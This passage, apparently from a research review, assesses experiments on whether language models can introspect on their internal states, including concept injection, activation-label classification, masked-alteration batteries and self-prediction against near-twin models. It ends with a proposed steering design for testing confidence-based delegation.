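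Lindsey ruled out some simple explanations for the model's reports. The injections didn't make the model say yes more often to unrelated questions. The detection rate was similar, at 18%, when the model could talk about any concept after reporting no injection, so an urge to mention the injected word doesn't explain the reports. The prompt's explanation of the experiment did matter. When the prompt left it out and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, injections raised the share of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but only two of 50 responses suggested introspection.

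Singh and colleagues list several follow-ups by other groups. One found the effect in an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and another trained a similar model to detect injections and reached 95.5% with no false alarms. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) argue that models detect that something happened but often can't identify what, and guess common words such as "apple".

### An injection or just something odd

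Singh and colleagues suspected that models detect any irregularity, whatever its source. They added a condition that leaves the activations unchanged but fills the start of the prompt with statements that the model is obsessed with a concept. The table shows how often two models reported an injected thought when they could only answer that there was an injection or that there was none.

| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Prompt about the concept |
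|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often after the strange prompt as after a real injection. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, also falsely reported injections after many of the strange prompts.

The team then offered a third choice, that someone had manipulated the prompt, and no model reliably distinguished the two manipulations. With one wording, Llama 3.1 70B showed a weak ability to do so. It reported some kind of manipulation on 78% of injection trials and 45% of prompt trials. When it did, it chose "injection" 52% of the time on injection trials and 38% of the time on prompt trials. The rates varied widely between concepts.

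The choice of layer may have made the task harder. The team used the settings at which each model detected injections best, which for Llama 3.1 70B meant injecting at layer 2 of 80. An injection that early may resemble a change in the input words. Lindsey's injections worked best about two-thirds of the way through the model.

Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two choices doesn't show introspection, but they don't conclude that these models lack it. They accept that the injection task gives the model information an outside reader doesn't have, but object that the model may process it as it would any other irregularity.

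### Labels computed from activations

A different design leaves the activations unaltered and has the model classify them. Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, showed models sentences describing moral or immoral behaviour. They averaged the activations for each sentence and labelled it 0 or 1 according to how far the average lay along a chosen direction. After seeing many labelled examples, the model had to predict the label of a new sentence.

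Predictions improved with more examples and were best for a direction that separated moral from immoral sentences. They were worse for directions without a clear meaning, especially those that accounted for little of the variation in the activations. Ji-An and colleagues infer that models can monitor only a small part of their internal activity.

The direction that was easiest to report is also the easiest to guess without seeing the activations, because anyone could notice that the sentences labelled 1 describe good deeds. Singh and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers that received only the word embeddings, the numbers a model assigns to each token before any layer processes it in context. These classifiers did as well as the models, and they were almost perfect for the direction with the most variation.

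The team also changed the labels so that they no longer followed the meaning of the sentences, and the models' performance fell towards chance. This suggests that the models had been learning an ordinary classification task from the examples. The drop is weaker evidence that they can't read their activations, because an arbitrary rule may be harder to learn from examples even for a system that can read them.

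The same criticism applies to *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), in which models predicted whether their activations favoured a fact they had learned in training or a false claim in the prompt. When the experimenters altered the activations, the models' predictions shifted accordingly. But Singh and colleagues found that classifiers given only the names in the question predicted the labels at least as well as the models did, perhaps because models retain facts about famous names more firmly. The intervention shows that the activations affect the prediction, but not that the model monitors them, because the altered activations also carry information about the names.

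*In-Context Neurofeedback* removes outside cues by fixing the visible text. The model writes the same neutral sentence 50 times and receives a score after each attempt, but is not told that the score depends on its activations. It can raise the score only by changing how it processes the sentence. Scores from a sentiment classifier rose over time whether the feedback rewarded positive activations, negative activations or neither. Across four models and three sets of sentences, the effects of feedback were sometimes significant, but they were small and inconsistent. The experiment tests control, which is harder than monitoring, but fixing the text would also help in a test of confidence.

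### A battery of questions about altered computation

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered the activations of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters while they worked on ordinary benchmark questions. The battery contains five kinds of question:

- Detection: did your computation change?
- Confidence: how sure are you of that answer?
- Localisation: where did it change?
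- Characterisation: what kind of thing changed?
- Reconstruction: what did the change remove?

Each altered trial has a matching sham trial in which nothing is changed, so a model that always answers yes gets no credit. The experiment also includes random alterations and a separate copy of the model that receives only the visible text.

No model's yes-or-no answers reliably distinguished alterations from shams. In the largest set, 11,216 pairs from two models, the AUROC was 0.5007. The activations did contain the information, since a linear predictor fitted to them detected the alterations with 95.8% accuracy in one model and 75.0% in the other, and made no errors at some later layers. A copy of Qwen2.5-7B trained to report such alterations got all 200 test trials right, so the procedure can detect the ability when a model has it.

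Ferrara calculates that any advantage over chance is below 0.15 percentage points of AUROC. That limit reflects the models' uniform answers more than their sensitivity. Qwen2.5-7B supplied about two-thirds of the pairs and said on essentially every trial that nothing had changed, so its reports lacked variation, as entropy did in thinking mode. A constant answer gives an AUROC of 0.5 with almost no margin of error, whether the model has no signal or has one too weak to make it say yes.

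The confidence question avoided this problem. Ferrara scores confidence by calibration error, by the average squared gap between confidence and correctness, and by how well it ranks right detection answers above wrong ones (AUROC). In a smaller test, Qwen2.5-7B always answered "no change", but its average confidence in that answer was 0.86 on sham trials and 0.62 on altered ones. The AUROC was 0.647, with a 95% interval from 0.57 to 0.72. The test compared altered trials with shams, not with random alterations, so general disruption could have lowered the model's confidence.

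Many language models may have a high threshold for saying yes. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments on Gemma 3 27B with a prompt like Lindsey's. According to Singh and colleagues' description of the paper, adding one general-purpose vector to the activations increased detection reports by about 75% while leaving most of the underlying computation intact.

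The other parts of the battery produced little usable data. Models declined to name a layer in about four-fifths of localisation trials, and Ferrara left reconstruction unscored because the alterations didn't correspond to any concept a model could name. The results also provide almost no evidence about thinking mode. A reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek R1 yielded only 12 usable pairs because its traces often exceeded the length limit, and Qwen3-14B was excluded after giving five usable responses in 384 trials.

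### Predicting oneself better than a near-twin

Another way to test for privileged access is to check whether a model predicts itself better than it predicts other models, or better than other models predict it. Binder and colleagues (2024) found this advantage in models they trained to predict features of their own answers, such as the second character.

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model is always more similar to itself than to any other model, so it could have this advantage without introspecting. They tested 21 open models without extra training. For each pair of sentences, one grammatical and one not, they compared the log-probabilities the model gave the two sentences:

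Direct = log P(S₁) − log P(S₂)

The researchers then asked the model which sentence was better English and measured its preference between the two possible replies. If model A introspects, its replies should match its own Direct scores better than they match model B's, even when B is nearly identical. Some of the models differed only in the random numbers used to start their training.

The team analysed 294 of 1,048 sentence pairs, leaving out those on which nearly all the models agreed, because such pairs offer little chance to observe introspection. A model's replies matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of very similar models. Within a single model, replies and probabilities agreed only modestly (a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), although both were usually right about the grammar.

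The comparison with twins could miss real introspection. Suppose model A's replies depend only on its own scores and correlate with them at 0.30. If A's scores correlate with those of its twin B at 0.95, A's replies will correlate with B's scores at 0.285. The difference of 0.015 is too small to detect with 294 pairs. In this simple case, the expected correlation between A's replies and another model's scores is proportional to the similarity between the two models, so controlling for similarity would remove A's advantage entirely. The low agreement within each model is therefore better evidence against introspection than the lack of an advantage over twins.

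Binder and colleagues got their positive result after training, which may have created the skill, as it may have with stated confidence. A model could also succeed by self-simulation, working out internally what it would answer and then reading off the second character. Self-simulation uses information that an outsider lacks, but it needn't involve monitoring.

Singh and colleagues consider a study by Plunkett and colleagues (2025) the most carefully controlled positive result. Plunkett and colleagues trained GPT-4o to make choices for 100 imaginary people, such as which flat to buy, using random weights for five attributes of each option. The weights never appeared in the training data. When asked how much each attribute mattered, the model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, compared with 0.10 for a model without this training. The model couldn't have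 guessed random weights from common sense, and it gave its reports without seeing its choices. But training may have stored facts about the model's preferences, which it could later recall without monitoring a decision as it happened.

### What each definition requires

These studies disagree partly because they use different definitions. The table applies each definition to a model that appears to delegate questions when an internal confidence signal is weak.

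| Definition | What it requires | What a delegation test would need |
|---|---|---|
| Comşa and Shanahan | An accurate self-report caused by the internal state | Evidence that changing the signal changes the decision |
| Binder and colleagues | Knowledge that comes from internal states and not from training data | A second model trained on the same record that predicts the decisions less well |
| Song, Mahowald and Hu | Better prediction of oneself than of a nearly identical model | A comparison with near-twins |
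| *In-Context Neurofeedback* | Information that a reader of the input and output can't reliably recover | Controls for everything in the text |
| Song, Lederman and colleagues | More reliable information than any outside process of equal or lower cost | A comparison with classifiers and other models given the same question |
| Lindsey | Accuracy, a causal link that doesn't run through the model's own output, and an internal representation of the state | An intervention, a decision without a freshly written trace, and evidence about the mechanism |
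| Singh and colleagues | Privileged access and a process that represents another of the model's own processes | Evidence about the mechanism |

### Why more variation in entropy isn't enough

Sampling several traces or choosing harder questions can restore the variation in entropy, but a correlation between entropy and decisions could still come from cues that affect both. If the obscurity of a question correlates at 0.7 with both entropy and delegation, and nothing else connects the two, then entropy and delegation will correlate at 0.49 without any introspection.

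Controlling for obscurity removes this correlation only if the experimenter can measure obscurity well. If the measure correlates at 0.8 with true obscurity, the partial correlation is still 0.26, which would be highly significant on 447 questions. The Delegate Game's list of cues has this weakness.

Experimenters can control for cues without listing them. They can train an input-only classifier to predict entropy from the text of other questions, then control for its predictions. The classifier may pick up cues that no person would think of. But a sufficiently powerful classifier would also be able to predict many of the answers, and controlling for its predictions could remove the effect of real introspection along with that of the cues. This is why Song, Lederman and colleagues limit how much computation the outsider may use.

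If a test changes the model's confidence signal but keeps the question the same on every trial, cues in the wording can't explain a difference in the model's decisions.

### A proposed combined design

The following design is a proposal, and the results described for it are hypothetical. It combines methods from the studies above and requires an open model whose activations the experimenter can read and change.

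1. Measure uncertainty: with thinking on, sample 20 traces for each of 400 questions and calculate the marginal answer entropy. Use a pilot to find questions on which the answers vary, then discard the pilot's traces so that chance disagreements don't inflate the estimates.
2. Collect decisions: in separate runs with thinking off, have the model answer or delegate each question.
3. Control for cues: correlate entropy with delegation after removing what an input-only classifier and a second model of similar ability can predict.
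4. Find the signal: on other questions, fit a linear predictor of marginal entropy to the activations at the end of the question, as Kossen and colleagues did for short answers.
5. Change the signal: while the model decides, push the activations towards higher or lower confidence on randomly chosen trials.
6. Run comparisons: include sham trials, pushes in random directions that disturb the output equally, and pushes along directions that predict topic or length.

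At the 8,000 tokens per trace assumed earlier, the sampling would take 64 million tokens. The decisions take little compute, since detecting a rise in delegation from 50% to 60% with 80% power requires about 390 trials in each condition.

If the model uses the signal, a push towards lower confidence should make it delegate more, and a push towards higher confidence should make it delegate less. But a push might only make the word for delegating more likely. To check, the experimenter can ask on half the trials whether the teammate should answer, and on the other half whether the model should. A bias towards "yes" would then increase delegation on the first question and reduce it on the second. The experimenter should also have the model answer the questions under the same pushes. If its accuracy falls, the push has changed the model's ability to answer as well as its confidence.

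A second version would test decisions made after reasoning. The experimenter inserts the same completed reasoning trace on every trial and shifts the internal signal while the model processes it. The test can work even if the conditional answer entropy is close to zero throughout, because the shifts supply the variation. An outside reader would see identical text in every condition, so a change in the decisions would have to come from inside the model.

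If the pushes have no effect, the predictor may rely on information that the model doesn't use, or later layers may have compensated for the pushes. The experimenter can train a copy of the model to base its decisions on the signal, then repeat the procedure on it. If the pushes don't change even that copy's decisions, the test couldn't have detected introspection in the original.
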